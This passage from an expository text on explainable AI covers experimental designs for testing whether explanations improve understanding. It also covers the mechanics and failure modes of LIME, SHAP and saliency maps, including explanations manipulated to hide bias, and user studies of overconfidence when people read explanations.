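Everyone then solved ten new problems without help. The group with useful explanations missed the best age by 2.52 years on average, compared with 3.05 for the group with empty explanations and 2.87 for the group with none. The difference between useful and empty explanations was statistically significant, but the one between useful explanations and none was not. The group with useful explanations did earn significantly larger bonuses for accuracy. People were about equally satisfied with the AI agent whether its explanations were useful or empty. Without the group with empty explanations, the researchers might have taken this satisfaction as evidence that the useful explanations worked.

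Another kind of control is a scrambled explanation, such as a list of reasons taken from another applicant's case. It matches the real explanations in length and format, but it may mislead people. If people predict better with real explanations than with scrambled ones, the real ones may have helped or the scrambled ones may have made predictions worse. Comparing both with a condition that has no explanation can separate these possibilities.

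The test cases should be new, so that people can't rely on memory, and should include some where the model's decision differs from what common sense suggests. Suppose a lender's network ignores debt for anyone who has lived at the same address for ten years. With ordinary applicants, someone using common sense might predict 18 of 20 decisions correctly. But if a test of 20 includes ten long-term residents whom the network approves despite large debts, someone who expects large debts to lead to refusal will get those ten wrong and score at most 50%. The network's decisions on the other ten should match common sense, or people could succeed by reversing their first guess.

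Researchers also need to decide whether people see explanations during the test. If they do, the test may measure how well people can read an explanation. Withholding explanations during the test, as the Social Security experiment did, measures what people have learned and can use without them.

An experimenter who finds no benefit from an explanation also needs to know whether people failed to understand it or never read it. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025) hid an instruction in an explanation, telling people to choose a particular answer, and 87% of people missed it, although all of them had passed an ordinary attention check. The researchers admit that they hid it too well. It also appeared in an easy case where the AI agreed with everyone's first choice, which gave people little reason to read further.

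Finally, people in every group should rate their understanding before and after the test. If their ratings fall, the test may have exposed gaps in their knowledge. But Meyers and colleagues found that ratings can also fall for things people haven't tried to explain, so researchers have to compare the fall in the group that received explanations to the falls in the other groups.

### An invented example

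Suppose an experimenter asks people to predict whether a lending model that approves half the applicants will approve each of 20 people. Before the test, those who have read explanations rate their understanding at 5.5 out of 7 on average, and those who have not rate theirs at 4.0. The first group then gets 55% of the predictions right, and the second gets 54%. All of these figures are invented.

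Since guessing would produce 50%, the experimenter can correct for chance with this formula:

corrected score = (score − 0.5) / 0.5

This gives 0 for guessing and 1 for a perfect score. The group with explanations gets (0.55 − 0.5) / 0.5 = 0.10, and the group without gets (0.54 − 0.5) / 0.5 = 0.08. A group would average 0.10 if each person knew the answers to two of the 20 cases and guessed the other 18, because they would average 2 + 9 = 11 correct answers, or 55%. A group would also average 0.10 if one person in ten knew every answer and the rest guessed. The experimenter has to look at individual scores to tell these apart.

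The importance of the small difference depends on how many people were tested. When Baer and colleagues planned their experiment, they assumed individual scores would have a standard deviation of about 17 percentage points. With that spread and 50 people in each group, the 95% confidence interval for the effect of the explanations would run from about −6 to +8 percentage points. The experimenter could rule out an average gain of two correct predictions in 20, which is 10 points, but not a gain of one. With only ten people in each group, the experimenter could not rule out even a gain of three.

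So with 50 people per group, the experimenter may conclude that the explanations considerably raised people's sense of understanding but improved their predictions little or not at all. People may still have learned something that these 20 cases did not test, such as which changes would get a refused applicant approved. The test may also have been too hard, which the experimenter could check by telling another group the model's actual rule. If that group also scored about 55%, the test could not have detected understanding in anyone.

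The experimenter also cannot subtract one result from the other to measure the illusion, since 1.5 points on a rating scale and 0.02 on a corrected score have no common unit. The comparison would be more informative if the instructions had defined each rating, as Rozenblit and Keil's did with the crossbow example. If a 5 meant "I could predict most of this model's decisions on difficult cases", then people who chose it and scored 55% on such cases overrated themselves.

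Adding a group that received empty explanations would help identify what raised the confidence ratings. If that group's average rating were also about 5.5, the presence of any explanation could account for the increase. If the average stayed near 4.0, the content of the real explanations must have made people more confident, even though it hardly improved their predictions.

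## What post hoc explanations leave out or get wrong

People can misunderstand an accurate explanation, but some explanations would mislead even a careful reader because they omit or misstate what the model does. LIME and SHAP reduce a complicated model to a list of scores, and what a reader can learn from those scores depends on how each method calculates them.

### How LIME fits a simple model

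Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced LIME in *Why Should I Trust You?* to explain a single prediction by any classifier. For a refused loan application, LIME runs the classifier on altered copies of the application and fits a weighted sum of the application's features to the outputs. Copies that resemble the original count for more in the fit. The weights on the features are the explanation.

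In symbols, LIME looks for the simple model *g* that minimises

Σ π(*z*) × (*f*(*z*) − *g*(*z*))² + Ω(*g*)

Here *f* is the network, and the sum runs over the altered copies *z*. Ω(*g*) penalises complexity, usually by capping the number of features in the list. The closeness weight π(*z*) equals exp(−*D*²/σ²), where *D* is the distance between the copy and the original. Someone has to choose the width σ, which determines how far a copy can be from the original and still carry much weight.

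LIME can expose serious faults that a program's accuracy doesn't reveal. Ribeiro and colleagues applied it to a program that sorted newsgroup messages into Christianity and atheism and classified 94% of new messages correctly. For one message, the influential words included "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those belonged to the atheism group.

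The same paper warned that a faithful explanation of this form may not exist if the model is highly non-linear even close to the case being explained. LIME can estimate how well its sum matches the network on the sampled copies, and the paper suggested showing that estimate to the user.

### How SHAP divides the credit

SHAP, described in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017), uses the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a payment among players who earned it together. The players are the features, and the payment is the difference between the model's output for a given case and its average output. SHAP reveals the features one at a time, averaging over the possible values of those still hidden, and credits each feature with the resulting change. The order can affect the result, so SHAP averages over every order.

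The score for feature *i* is

φ*ᵢ* = Σ [|*S*|! (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*!] × [*v*(*S* with *i*) − *v*(*S*)]

There are *n* features, and the sum runs over every set *S* that leaves out *i*. The quantity *v*(*S*) is the average output when only the features in *S* are visible. The fraction is the share of feature orderings in which exactly the features in *S* come before *i*. Thirty features form more than a billion sets, so software normally estimates the scores.

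Lundberg and Lee proved that only one way of dividing the credit has three properties. The scores and the average add up to the model's output, an absent feature scores zero, and a feature's score doesn't fall if the model changes so that the feature contributes at least as much in every combination as before. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that the theorem applies only once someone has chosen *v*, the rule for handling hidden features, and that this choice affects the scores. The theorem therefore doesn't prove that SHAP scores are the correct ones.

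### A model that approves exactly one "yes"

Suppose an application form has two yes/no questions. Applicants are equally likely to answer "yes" or "no" to each, and the two answers are independent. The model approves applicants who answer "yes" to exactly one question, the same rule that the small network built from an AND unit and an OR unit followed. If approval counts as 1 and refusal as 0, the average output is 0.5.

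If an applicant answers "yes" and then "no", revealing either answer alone leaves the average output at 0.5, because the other answer could still be "yes" or "no". Revealing the other answer then raises the output to 1, so the answer revealed second is credited with the whole 0.5 increase. Averaged over the two possible orders, each answer gets +0.25. If an applicant answers "yes" twice, the output is 0 and each answer gets −0.25.

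The same "yes" to the first question therefore helps one applicant and hurts the other. Both sets of scores add up correctly, since 0.5 + 0.25 + 0.25 = 1 and 0.5 − 0.25 − 0.25 = 0. But neither shows that the effect of one answer depends on the other. An ordinary scorecard could have produced the first applicant's scores too, if it awarded half a point for "yes" to the first question and half a point for "no" to the second:

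| First answer | Second answer | "Exactly one" model | Scorecard |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | no | 1 | 1 |
| yes | yes | 0 | 0.5 |
| no | no | 0 | 0.5 |
| no | yes | 1 | 0 |

The first applicant would receive an output of 1 and two scores of +0.25 from either system. If she reversed both answers, the first system would still approve her, but the second would give her nothing.

LIME has a similar problem. Suppose it tests all four combinations, giving a copy with one changed answer a third of the original's weight and a copy with two changed answers a ninth. Each of the first applicant's answers then gets +0.5. If all four combinations have equal weight, each answer gets 0. The scores therefore depend on the width σ, which sets these weights, even though the model is the same.

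With the scores of +0.5, LIME's sum is 0.875 for the original application, 0.375 after either single change and −0.125 after both. If a sum above 0.5 counts as approval, LIME predicts three of the four decisions correctly. It wrongly predicts a denial when both changes are made, which is the case that would have shown how the model works.

### Testing whether an explanation is faithful

One test of faithfulness is to check LIME's sum against the model's outputs. Another is to remove or alter the features with the highest scores and see how much the output changes. The second test works best when features act separately. A model that approves anyone with at least one "yes" will still approve an applicant with two if she changes only one answer. Altering one answer at a time would therefore suggest that neither matters, even though together they are the whole reason for the approval.

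Even when the test works, readers may misinterpret a high score. Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, describe "suppressor" variables, which have no statistical relationship to the outcome but help the model predict it. Suppose a skin sensor's reading rises with both fever and the warmth of the room, and a network corrects for this by subtracting the room temperature. Changing the room temperature would change the output, so a high score for room temperature accurately describes the network. But a doctor might wrongly conclude from that score that patients in cold rooms are more likely to have a fever.

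An explanation can also be completely faithful to the model but uninformative. In *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) give the example of an explanation that only repeats the model's prediction. It is accurate, but the recipient learns nothing new from it.

Researchers seldom have a known correct explanation of a large network against which to compare the explanations a method produces. Some have instead tested methods by finding cases where the explanations should change and checking whether they do.

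### Saliency maps of untrained networks

A saliency map is meant to highlight the pixels that mattered most when a network classified an image. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) reasoned that if such a map reflects what a network has learned, it should change when that learning is erased. They replaced the weights of several image classifiers, including one trained on the large ImageNet collection of photographs, with random numbers, layer by layer from the output back. At each stage they compared the new map with the original.

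In a second test, they shuffled the labels on the training images and trained the same type of network until it got more than 95% of the shuffled labels right. It could do this only by memorising the images, and it did no better than guessing on new images. They then compared its maps with those of a network trained on the correct labels.

Maps made from plain gradients, which measure how the output would respond to a tiny change in each pixel, passed both tests. GradCAM, which uses gradients at a late layer of the network, also passed. Guided Backpropagation, a gradient variant that discards negative signals and produces cleaner pictures, failed, as did Guided GradCAM, which combines it with GradCAM. In the first test, the maps from these two methods stayed nearly the same even after all the network's weights were randomized.

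Other methods gave mixed results. With integrated gradients, the outline of a bird remained visible after several blocks of the network had been given random weights, but the correlation between the original and new scores, with their signs included, fell to zero almost immediately. Adebayo and colleagues also ran an edge detector, which finds outlines in a picture without using a network, and its output looked much like some of the maps. Someone who saw an outline of the bird could easily take it as evidence that the network had recognised the bird.

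Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argued that the images may explain part of this result. A picture of a handwritten digit contains only the digit, so a map might highlight it whether the network is trained or random. They designed tasks in which the correct map should differ from a random network's map. In one, each image combined two photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and the network had to name the object from a particular group. The trained network's maps highlighted only the espresso, while the random network's highlighted both. Here, Guided Backpropagation did as well as plain gradients.

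*Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) also concludes that failing the randomisation test does not show that a method ignores a network's weights in general. This corrects the 2018 study's broader conclusion but not its observations. On an ordinary photograph of a single object, a Guided Backpropagation map may still look much the same whether or not the network has learned anything, so a sensible-looking map is not a reliable check on the network. Yona and Greenfeld add that passing the test means little, since their version could not distinguish the two methods.

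### Methods that disagree about the same case

LIME and SHAP can identify different features as most important for the same decision. Krishna and colleagues drew attention to such disagreements in 2022, and in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*, Fleisher counts them among the main practical problems for these methods. Günther and colleagues reviewed this and later work and report that explanation methods still tend to give widely different results and are sensitive to their settings.

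A post hoc explanation can leave out relevant features without containing any error. For example, a unit that computes max(0, *r* − *d*) from an applicant's residence *r* and debt *d* outputs 0 when *r* = 2 and *d* = 5. A gradient explanation scores both features at 0, because a tiny change in either would not change the output.

SHAP compares the applicant with others. Lundberg and Lee describe a shortcut that gives each hidden feature its average value. If the average applicant has *r* = 5 and *d* = 2, and so receives 3, SHAP divides a shortfall of 3 between the two features. Revealing either the short residence or the large debt brings the output down to 0, so each gets −1.5. If the average applicant instead has *r* = 3 and *d* = 0, the output is also 3, but revealing the residence first lowers it by only 1, while revealing the debt first lowers it by 3. Averaged over both orders, residence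 gets −0.5 and debt gets −2.5.

These three sets of scores measure different things about one applicant. The gradient measures the effect of small changes, and the SHAP scores explain how the applicant differs from a particular average. The letters that lenders send after refusing a loan also depend on the comparison group. Disagreement between methods therefore does not prove that any of them is unfaithful, but someone who receives only the list cannot tell what it measures. A lender could also try several methods and send the list it likes best. Stating the method, the comparison group and the treatment of hidden features would help, and *Local Additive Feature Attribution* proposes a checklist for reporting them.

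### How a biased model can look fair

A provider can deliberately design a model so that its explanations look innocent. Slack and colleagues published such attacks in 2020. Günther and colleagues cite more recent work in which researchers developed models and "harmless" explanations together, as well as a 2024 result that auditing explanations after the fact is hard.

Such attacks can exploit the fact that SHAP may run the model on people who do not exist. Suppose half of a lender's applicants belong to group A and live in the east of a city, while the other half belong to group B and live in the west. The lender's model approves everyone in group A and refuses everyone in group B. For an approved applicant, SHAP has 0.5 to divide between group and address. The usual way to calculate *v* fills in hidden features without regard to the known ones, which here produces imaginary applicants,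 such as a member of group A who lives in the west.

If the model would approve that person and refuse a member of group B who lives in the east, SHAP assigns all 0.5 to group and nothing to address. If the model would instead refuse the first imaginary person and approve the second, SHAP assigns all 0.5 to address and nothing to group. The lender can therefore change the explanation completely without changing its decision about any real applicant. Günther and colleagues prove that when two features always have the same value in the data, SHAP scores of this type place no restriction on the predictions of models from one broad class beyond what the prediction itself reveals.

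SHAP's original definition avoids imaginary applicants by averaging only over values that occur together. Group and address then get 0.25 each, no matter how the model treats imaginary applicants. But group gets 0.25 even if the model never uses it. Afroogh and colleagues mention a real problem of this type, in which an explanation makes a model seem to rely on race when it relies on a less sensitive feature correlated with race, such as age.

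The lender's approval rates show more reliably whether the model treats the two groups differently, since they are 100% for one group and 0% for the other whichever version of SHAP is used. An auditor checking for unequal treatment should start by comparing a model's decisions about each group. Afroogh and colleagues also report that the faithfulness of explanations can vary with people's race and gender, so a method that performs well on average may be less accurate for some of the people most concerned about bias.

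### Proofs about what explanations can establish

According to Oh (2024), in *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability*, Bilodeau and colleagues proved in 2024 that feature attribution methods such as SHAP can do no better than random guessing when used to infer how a neural network behaves. Oh adds that the researchers had more success with methods designed for a specific task. For example, to find out whether a higher income would get an applicant approved, an engineer can raise the income in the input and run the model again.

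Günther and colleagues, in a version of their paper dated November 30, 2026, ask what a person learns from an explanation that they couldn't have learned from the prediction alone. They start with all the models the person considers possible and remove those that would have made a different prediction. They then remove those that would have had a different explanation. The explanation is informative if, after this second step, the remaining models can produce fewer patterns of predictions on some random sample of other cases than they could before it.

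The two-question form shows why a person's background knowledge matters. Suppose the first applicant knows that the model only outputs 0 or 1. Her approval is compatible with eight rules, because the model could approve or refuse each of the other three combinations of answers. Her SHAP scores add up to 0.5, so the average output must also be 0.5, and the model must approve two of the four combinations. Three rules fit this, but only "exactly one yes" gives each answer +0.25, so she can work out the whole rule. If she thinks the model might also output 0.5, she can't rule out the scorecard.

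Günther and colleagues prove that many common explanations are uninformative when the model can be arbitrarily complex. A gradient gives the slope of the model at one point. But if the model can be any differentiable function, one could change that slope by altering a tiny region around the point, without changing the predictions for any of the sampled cases. Knowing the slope therefore rules out nothing about those predictions. SHAP scores are uninformative for decision trees with any number of splits, even though the scores also depend on cases far from the one being explained. Any finite number of such explanations is still uninformative.

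The same methods become informative once the person knows that the model is simple enough. Gradients are informative if the slope can change only gradually, and SHAP scores are if the tree's size is limited. Explanations of complex models can also be informative if they come with a guarantee. A rule such as "applicants with over ten years at one address and no debt are approved" is informative if it always holds, but not if it holds 95% of the time and the tree can be of any size. A counterfactual is informative if it is the smallest change that would have led to approval, because then nobody who differs less from the applicant would be approved. In practice, software usually searches for counterfactuals without guaranteeing that it finds the smallest change.

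Explanations of actual lending models may still have value, since those models may be smoother or simpler than the worst case. But these theorems show that a recipient needs some reason to believe this before drawing conclusions about other applicants. Günther and colleagues suggest supplying that reason with the explanation, for instance by reporting how stable the model is near the case being explained. They consider the lack of guarantees a bigger problem for legal and safety-critical uses, where people expect explanations to be reliable, than for exploring data or finding bugs.

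Oh describes results from 2024 and 2025 showing that finding explanations that are both readable and accurate is computationally intractable for most models beyond the simplest. Even when a short, faithful explanation exists, it may be impossible to find in a reasonable time.

### Rationalisation or idealisation

In 2021, Babic and colleagues called post hoc explanations of medical AI "fool's gold" that provides only "ersatz understanding". They argued that methods like LIME produce rationalisations, which are plausible reasons that may have no connection to what the model did. Creel had already called LIME's explanations "ersatz".

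Fleisher reconstructs the objection as follows. LIME's linear model computes a different function from the network's, and it sometimes predicts different outputs. An explanation with both faults probably doesn't provide much understanding, so LIME's explanations probably don't either. Fleisher accepts that LIME has both faults but denies that they prevent understanding, because many good scientific models share them.

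His main example beyond the gas laws is a model of vampire bats. A bat that fails to feed can starve, but others will share regurgitated blood with it. Biologists use a model to explain how this sharing could evolve. In the model, bats meet in pairs and gain in the long run by helping those that help them. The model assumes an infinite population that reproduces asexually. Both assumptions are false, but they remove complications that would hide the advantage of returning favours.

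According to Fleisher, LIME's false assumptions have similar benefits. They make the explanation simple enough to use, mark some features as unimportant by setting their influence to zero, and direct attention to patterns that people care about. In one well-known case, LIME's explanations of a program that told wolves from huskies highlighted the snow in the background. The program's designers could learn that it was wrongly relying on the snow, even though LIME's linear model adds up separate contributions from patches of the picture and the program did not.

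The comparison between LIME's explanations and idealised scientific models is weakest when LIME assigns a feature zero weight. Fleisher says that this kind of idealisation works because it is obviously false, so any competent user understands that the modeller means "this doesn't matter". Every biologist knows, for example, that no bat population is infinite. But when LIME assigns zero to debt, a loan applicant can't tell whether the lender ignores debt, or whether debt would matter after a larger change or in combination with something else.

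Fleisher also defends LIME's focus on small changes, arguing that applicants are more likely to be able to make them. But this focus isn't always helpful. The applicant with *r* = 2 and *d* = 5 would get a score of zero for both features, but she needs to know about a larger change.

Whether an omission matters therefore depends on what someone asks. For the form with two questions, LIME's scores of +0.5 meet Strevens's standard for a harmless idealisation if an applicant asks what would happen if she changed one answer, but not if she asks about changing both. Physicists know roughly at what pressures the ideal gas law becomes inaccurate, but an applicant can't tell from LIME's list when its scores do.

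An engineer with access to the model can look for an explanation's limits by changing several highlighted features together, altering features the explanation left out, and trying cases further from the original. If the explanation keeps predicting the results, she has good evidence that it omitted only what didn't matter for such cases. Testing a network this way is often easier than testing a model of bats, because she can run the network as many times as she likes. A refused applicant can't run these tests and has to rely on someone else to have run them and reported the results.

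Fleisher acknowledges the worry that LIME might produce "just-so stories". He answers that people should judge its explanations as they judge other scientific models, by their predictive success and other merits. He concedes that many current uses may not meet that standard, given that the methods disagree with each other and are vulnerable to attack. His argument refutes the claim that post hoc explanations could never provide understanding, but it doesn't establish how often they do.

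*In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring, 2025) offers a more practical defence, arguing that people rely on human experts even though the experts' explanations often fail to match the processes that produced their judgements. It also cites a 2024 study in which radiologists using an AI system were 4.7 percentage points more accurate at identifying lung lesions when the system highlighted parts of the X-ray than when they used it without the highlights. This is a good reason to use the highlights but weaker evidence that the radiologists understood the system, since a highlight could help by making them look again at a suspicious area.

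An explanation can be both simple and faithful, although Afroogh and colleagues think explanations of complex models are either faithful and too complicated for users or simple and inaccurate. *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations* (2026) describes the same dilemma. The rule "The model approves applicants with exactly one yes" is easy to understand and completely faithful, but LIME and SHAP miss it because a list of separate scores cannot express it. The dilemma is harder to escape for a network whose behaviour has no short description in any form.

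### Using explanations to learn about the world

Oh defends post hoc methods as a way for scientists to learn about the phenomena that models predict. He argues that approximate explanations can contribute to scientific knowledge if researchers state the limits of these explanations and test the ideas they suggest.

His example is a 2024 study of type 2 diabetes by Klein and colleagues, who trained networks on images of pancreas tissue and used several methods to see what they relied on. People usually associate the disease with beta cells, which make insulin, but the best network relied mainly on other cells and on nerve structures. Because of the explanations, the researchers also measured how far fat cells were from the islets, which are clusters of hormone-producing cells. After adjusting for age, sex and body mass index, they found that the islets of people with diabetes were significantly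 closer to fat cells.

The measurements provided the evidence here, and would have done so even if the explanations had been unfaithful. The researchers used the explanations to decide what to measure, which is valuable when there are thousands of possibilities. The result still does not establish that nearby fat cells damage the islets.

In *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, Oh and Jin (2026) distinguish between testing a model's accuracy and testing an explanation's faithfulness. The first compares the model's predictions with what happens, and the second compares the explanation with the model. Neither compares how the model works with how the world works. Oh and Jin conclude that even a perfectly faithful explanation of a perfectly accurate model cannot, by itself, establish how a phenomenon is structured. It can suggest a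 hypothesis if existing theory, evidence from better-known systems or a possible experiment gives scientists a reason to take it seriously.

Suppose two gene variants always occur together in a medical database, but only the second causes a disease. A network that relies on the first variant can predict the disease perfectly, and a faithful explanation will attribute its predictions entirely to that variant. Another network could rely on the second variant and be just as accurate, with an equally faithful explanation. To find out which variant causes the disease, a biologist would need people or cells with only one of them.

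## What people learn from explanations and what they think they learn

In *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!* (2021), Chromik, Eiband and colleagues at LMU Munich adapted Rozenblit and Keil's zipper experiment to a lending model. They asked participants, most of whom had no practical knowledge of AI, to imagine that they were lending money through an online platform. Participants saw a table of 16 loan requests, each with a risk of default predicted by a random forest, a model that combines the votes of many decision trees. Shading based on SHAP scores marked a detail red if it raised the predicted risk and blue if it lowered it. Participants could load more requests, or enter an imaginary borrower and see the prediction.

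Forty people did this on a video call with a moderator, and 107 did it online by themselves. They rated their understanding of the model from 1 to 7 after exploring the explanations, after writing down how the model worked, after a test of eight questions about its predictions, and after seeing their results. The online group also gave a rating at the start, when the table contained predictions but no explanations.

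| Average rating after | Supervised group | Online group |
|---|---|---|
| seeing predictions only | – | 4.33 |
| exploring the explanations | 4.60 | 4.75 |
| writing an explanation | 3.95 | 4.61 |
| taking the test | 4.10 | 4.63 |
| seeing the results | 3.73 | 3.64 |

The supervised group became less confident when they had to write an explanation. The online group stayed confident until they saw their results. On average, the online group spent less than four minutes exploring the explanations, while the supervised group spent almost ten. By the end, 63% of the supervised group and 72% of the online group rated their understanding lower than they had after exploring the explanations. The supervised group answered an average of 2.85 questions correctly and the online group 2.66, compared with about 1.9 expected from guessing.

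The explanations account for only a small part of the online group's overconfidence. The group rated its understanding at 4.33 on average before seeing any explanations, and 0.42 higher afterwards. Some of that increase may have come from spending more time with the table, since everyone saw the version without explanations first. The fall in ratings at the end may also be partly a reaction to a bad mark. Everyone who took the test had seen explanations, so the study cannot establish whether the explanations taught them anything, and common sense about loans may have been enough to beat guessing.

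### Reading too much into an explanation

Six of the supervised participants thought aloud while they explored the table. All noticed that the features interacted, but they often misjudged how much. To remember what they had seen, they made up rules from a few cases. One rule, that self-employed people in rural areas are high-risk, overlooked another feature that also affected the predictions. Some assumed that having more dependants must always push the risk in the same direction, and called the model illogical when it didn't. Some also said it was hard to decide when to generalise from an unusual case.

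A list of scores for one applicant cannot settle that, because the same answer can help one applicant and hurt another, as it did on the form with two yes/no questions. In *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, Xuan, Small and colleagues (2024) tested whether people recognise what an explanation leaves open. They showed 200 people, most without a technical background, explanations of models that predicted disease risk. The models were simple enough to read directly, so the explanations were faithful and any mistakes came from the readers.

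Each person saw four types of explanation: a chart of how important each feature was to the model overall, a map of how the prediction would change as two features varied, a counterfactual, and a description of the model's structure. For each explanation, people judged one statement about something it conveyed and one about something it left open. The importance chart, for instance, leaves open how much each feature affected the prediction for a particular patient.

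When the explanation contained the answer, 85% of people were right about the map, 68% about the importance chart, 53% about the counterfactual and 50% about the model's structure. When it didn't, they did worse. Their best result was 39%, for the counterfactual. For the importance chart and the model's structure, people who missed the limitation were significantly more confident than people who recognised it.

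Xuan and colleagues conclude that explanations are more likely to mislead when they are easy to understand, but their data only partly support this. People found the model's structure the hardest to understand, yet they missed its limitations about as often as those of the map and the importance chart. Those who understood more of what the explanations conveyed were also no worse at recognising what was missing. The study used only one statement of each kind per explanation, so wording could account for some of the differences between types. There is stronger evidence that most people missed the limits of every type of explanation they saw.

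### A system that could not see colour

An explanation could still be useful if it helped people notice what a system can't do. In *The Illusion of Competence*, Sieker, Junker and colleagues (2024) tested this with AI systems that answer questions about pictures and give a one-sentence reason. They secretly gave the systems some of the pictures in greyscale, while participants saw them all in colour. They used only questions that a system answered correctly from the colour picture and wrongly from the greyscale one. Eighty people saw the answers alone, and another 80 also saw the reasons.

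The researchers expected the systems' reasons to reveal the fault, but the systems often guessed colours from the context. When asked what season a greyscale photograph of a park showed, one system answered "fall" because "the trees are green and the grass is dry".

People rated each system's ability to recognise colours from 1 to 5. For the greyscale pictures, the systems' average ratings ranged from 1.69 to 1.84 without reasons and from 1.93 to 2.36 with them. Ratings of overall competence also rose, from a range of 1.60–1.91 to 1.88–2.21. The reasons made people's judgements of colour recognition less accurate, but the ratings were still low, so the reasons did not persuade people that the systems worked well.

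The higher ratings for other abilities may have been reasonable. If a system correctly mentions a cylinder, that is some evidence that it can recognise shapes. Someone who reads about green trees beside a picture of green trees seems to have equally good evidence that the system can see green. Participants could not have known that the system had guessed the colour, so the mistake would be hard to avoid by reading more carefully.

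### Heatmaps that miss their target

Baer and colleagues wanted to know how faithful an explanation must be to help people. In their experiment with wavy lines, a heatmap was supposed to highlight the peak or valley that determined the AI's classification. They placed it correctly for one group and moved it sideways for three others, so that it overlapped the correct part of the line by 85%, 70% or 55%. The heatmap otherwise looked the same in every group. The researchers could set these levels exactly because they had created the lines and classifications themselves, without a real AI model.

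| Overlap with the right part | People | Average score on the test | People who named the right pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 51 | 69.0% | 14 |
| 85% | 51 | 62.5% | 17 |
| 70% | 50 | 54.4% | 4 |
| 55% | 48 | 52.5% | 2 |

Guessing would have produced a score of 50%. Scores were 14.6 percentage points lower at 70% overlap than with an accurate heatmap, but moving the heatmap further, to 55%, lowered them by only another 1.9 points. The researchers could rule out a drop of 10 points or more between 70% and 55%. They suggest a threshold between 100% and 70%, below which making an explanation less faithful does little further harm.

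The results don't show where the threshold lies. The group with 85% overlap scored 6.6 points lower than the group with accurate heatmaps, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 14.8 points lower to 1.7 points higher. A slightly misplaced heatmap might do considerable harm or none. Scores may have levelled off below 70% overlap simply because people in the 70% group were already scoring close to 50%, so their scores had little room to fall. On a task with an easier pattern, the difference between 70% and 55% overlap might matter.

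The averages don't show that people with accurate heatmaps tended to score either very well or near chance. Almost half of them predicted at least 16 of the 20 lines correctly, which fewer than one in a hundred people would do by guessing. In the groups with 70% and 55% overlap, nobody got more than 15 right. Misplacing the heatmap mainly reduced the number of people who learned to predict the AI, and the rest stayed near chance.

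The difference appeared early in the practice round, when people were told the correct answer after each prediction. The group with accurate heatmaps reliably did better than guessing by the seventh line, and none of the other groups reached that point within the 20 lines. Perhaps the misplaced heatmaps mostly prevented people from discovering the pattern. A heatmap with 70% overlap still covers most of the peak or valley, so someone who already knew what to look for might have used it successfully. Telling another group the rule beforehand could test this.

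Most people who did not find the right pattern thought they had found a different one. When the researchers asked all 200 people what the AI was using, 37 named the peaks and valleys, 126 named something else, such as the overall trend of the line, and 37 reported no pattern or described only the heatmap. The question may have encouraged some people to invent an answer. But a misplaced heatmap highlighted other features of the line, so people could accurately describe what they saw and still be wrong about what the AI was using.

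Even with accurate heatmaps, nine of the 23 high scorers named the wrong pattern. Baer and colleagues suggest that such people may have learned to use the heatmap without forming a correct idea of the AI's rule. Anyone who had learned only that would probably have to guess if the heatmap were taken away, while someone who recognised peaks and valleys might still find some of them.

People's ratings of their own understanding fell much less than their scores. With accurate heatmaps, 59% agreed that they understood how the AI worked. In the groups with 70% and 55% overlap, 40% and 37% respectively still agreed, though these groups hardly did better than guessing. Once the heatmap was misplaced, even by 15%, most of the ratings barely correlated with accuracy.

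This fits Trout's view that the feeling of understanding is a valid cue only when the explanation is accurate. But even with accurate heatmaps, the ratings correlated weakly with accuracy among the 23 high scorers (0.21 to 0.33) and hardly at all among the other 28 (−0.15 to 0.10). The groups are small, and splitting people by their scores can itself weaken a correlation. If the pattern is real, the people who understood the AI least could not tell this from how well they felt they understood it.

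Earlier experiments compared correct explanations with plainly wrong ones. According to Baer and colleagues, Morrison and colleagues found that incorrect explanations made people, especially non-experts, worse at identifying birds with an AI's help. Spitzer and colleagues found that, in a task about architectural styles, people who had received incorrect explanations also did worse later, when they worked without the AI.

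### Written and conversational explanations

Many people find charts of SHAP scores hard to read, and language models can now describe them in ordinary prose. *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel, 2026) showed 128 people seven explanation charts, with and without a description written by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. On a scale from 1 to 5, the descriptions raised average agreement with "I understand how the model works" from 3.61 to 3.96, and trust in the model's prediction from 3.76 to 4.01. The gains appeared for all seven charts and were largest among people with the least experience of such tools.

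Truss and colleagues measured only perceived understanding and trust. Participants did not have to predict anything or find an error, so it is unclear whether the descriptions taught them a lot or merely made the charts feel less intimidating. The descriptions could also include information that wasn't in the chart. One, about a heatmap of a circuit board, cited a study in which such heatmaps raised inspectors' detection of defects from 82% to 93%. Someone could trust the model more after reading this without understanding the heatmap any better.

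*Can Conversational XAI Improve User Performance?* (Kruschel, Rosenberger and colleagues, 2026) reports a preliminary study of 42 people that used objective tests. Participants predicted how many bicycles people would rent, with help from a readable model and charts of how each feature affected its predictions. The researchers had deliberately trained the model on too little data, so it made implausible predictions, such as higher demand in strong winds. One group could ask a chat assistant about the model, and the other could consult written questions and answers. Both groups then took tests without this help.

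| | Chat assistant | Written answers | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about how the model behaves | 50% | 47% | 20% |
| Questions about where it makes errors | 34% | 31% | 17% |
| Average error in rental predictions | 100.7 | 97.9 | – |

None of these differences was statistically significant. Kruschel and colleagues doubt that a much larger sample would change this, but their study is too small to rule out a useful benefit. For the questions about the model's behaviour, their figures imply a 95% confidence interval from roughly 9 points in favour of the written answers to 15 points in favour of the chat assistant. Participants used the help less than the researchers had hoped.

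Both groups predicted rentals better than the faulty model, whose average error was 120.6. Participants knew the model was imperfect and had practised with feedback on 16 cases, eight of which it got badly wrong. The researchers acknowledge that people may have corrected its predictions using common sense about cycling and the weather. The study also had no unaided group, so it can't establish whether either form of help was useful.

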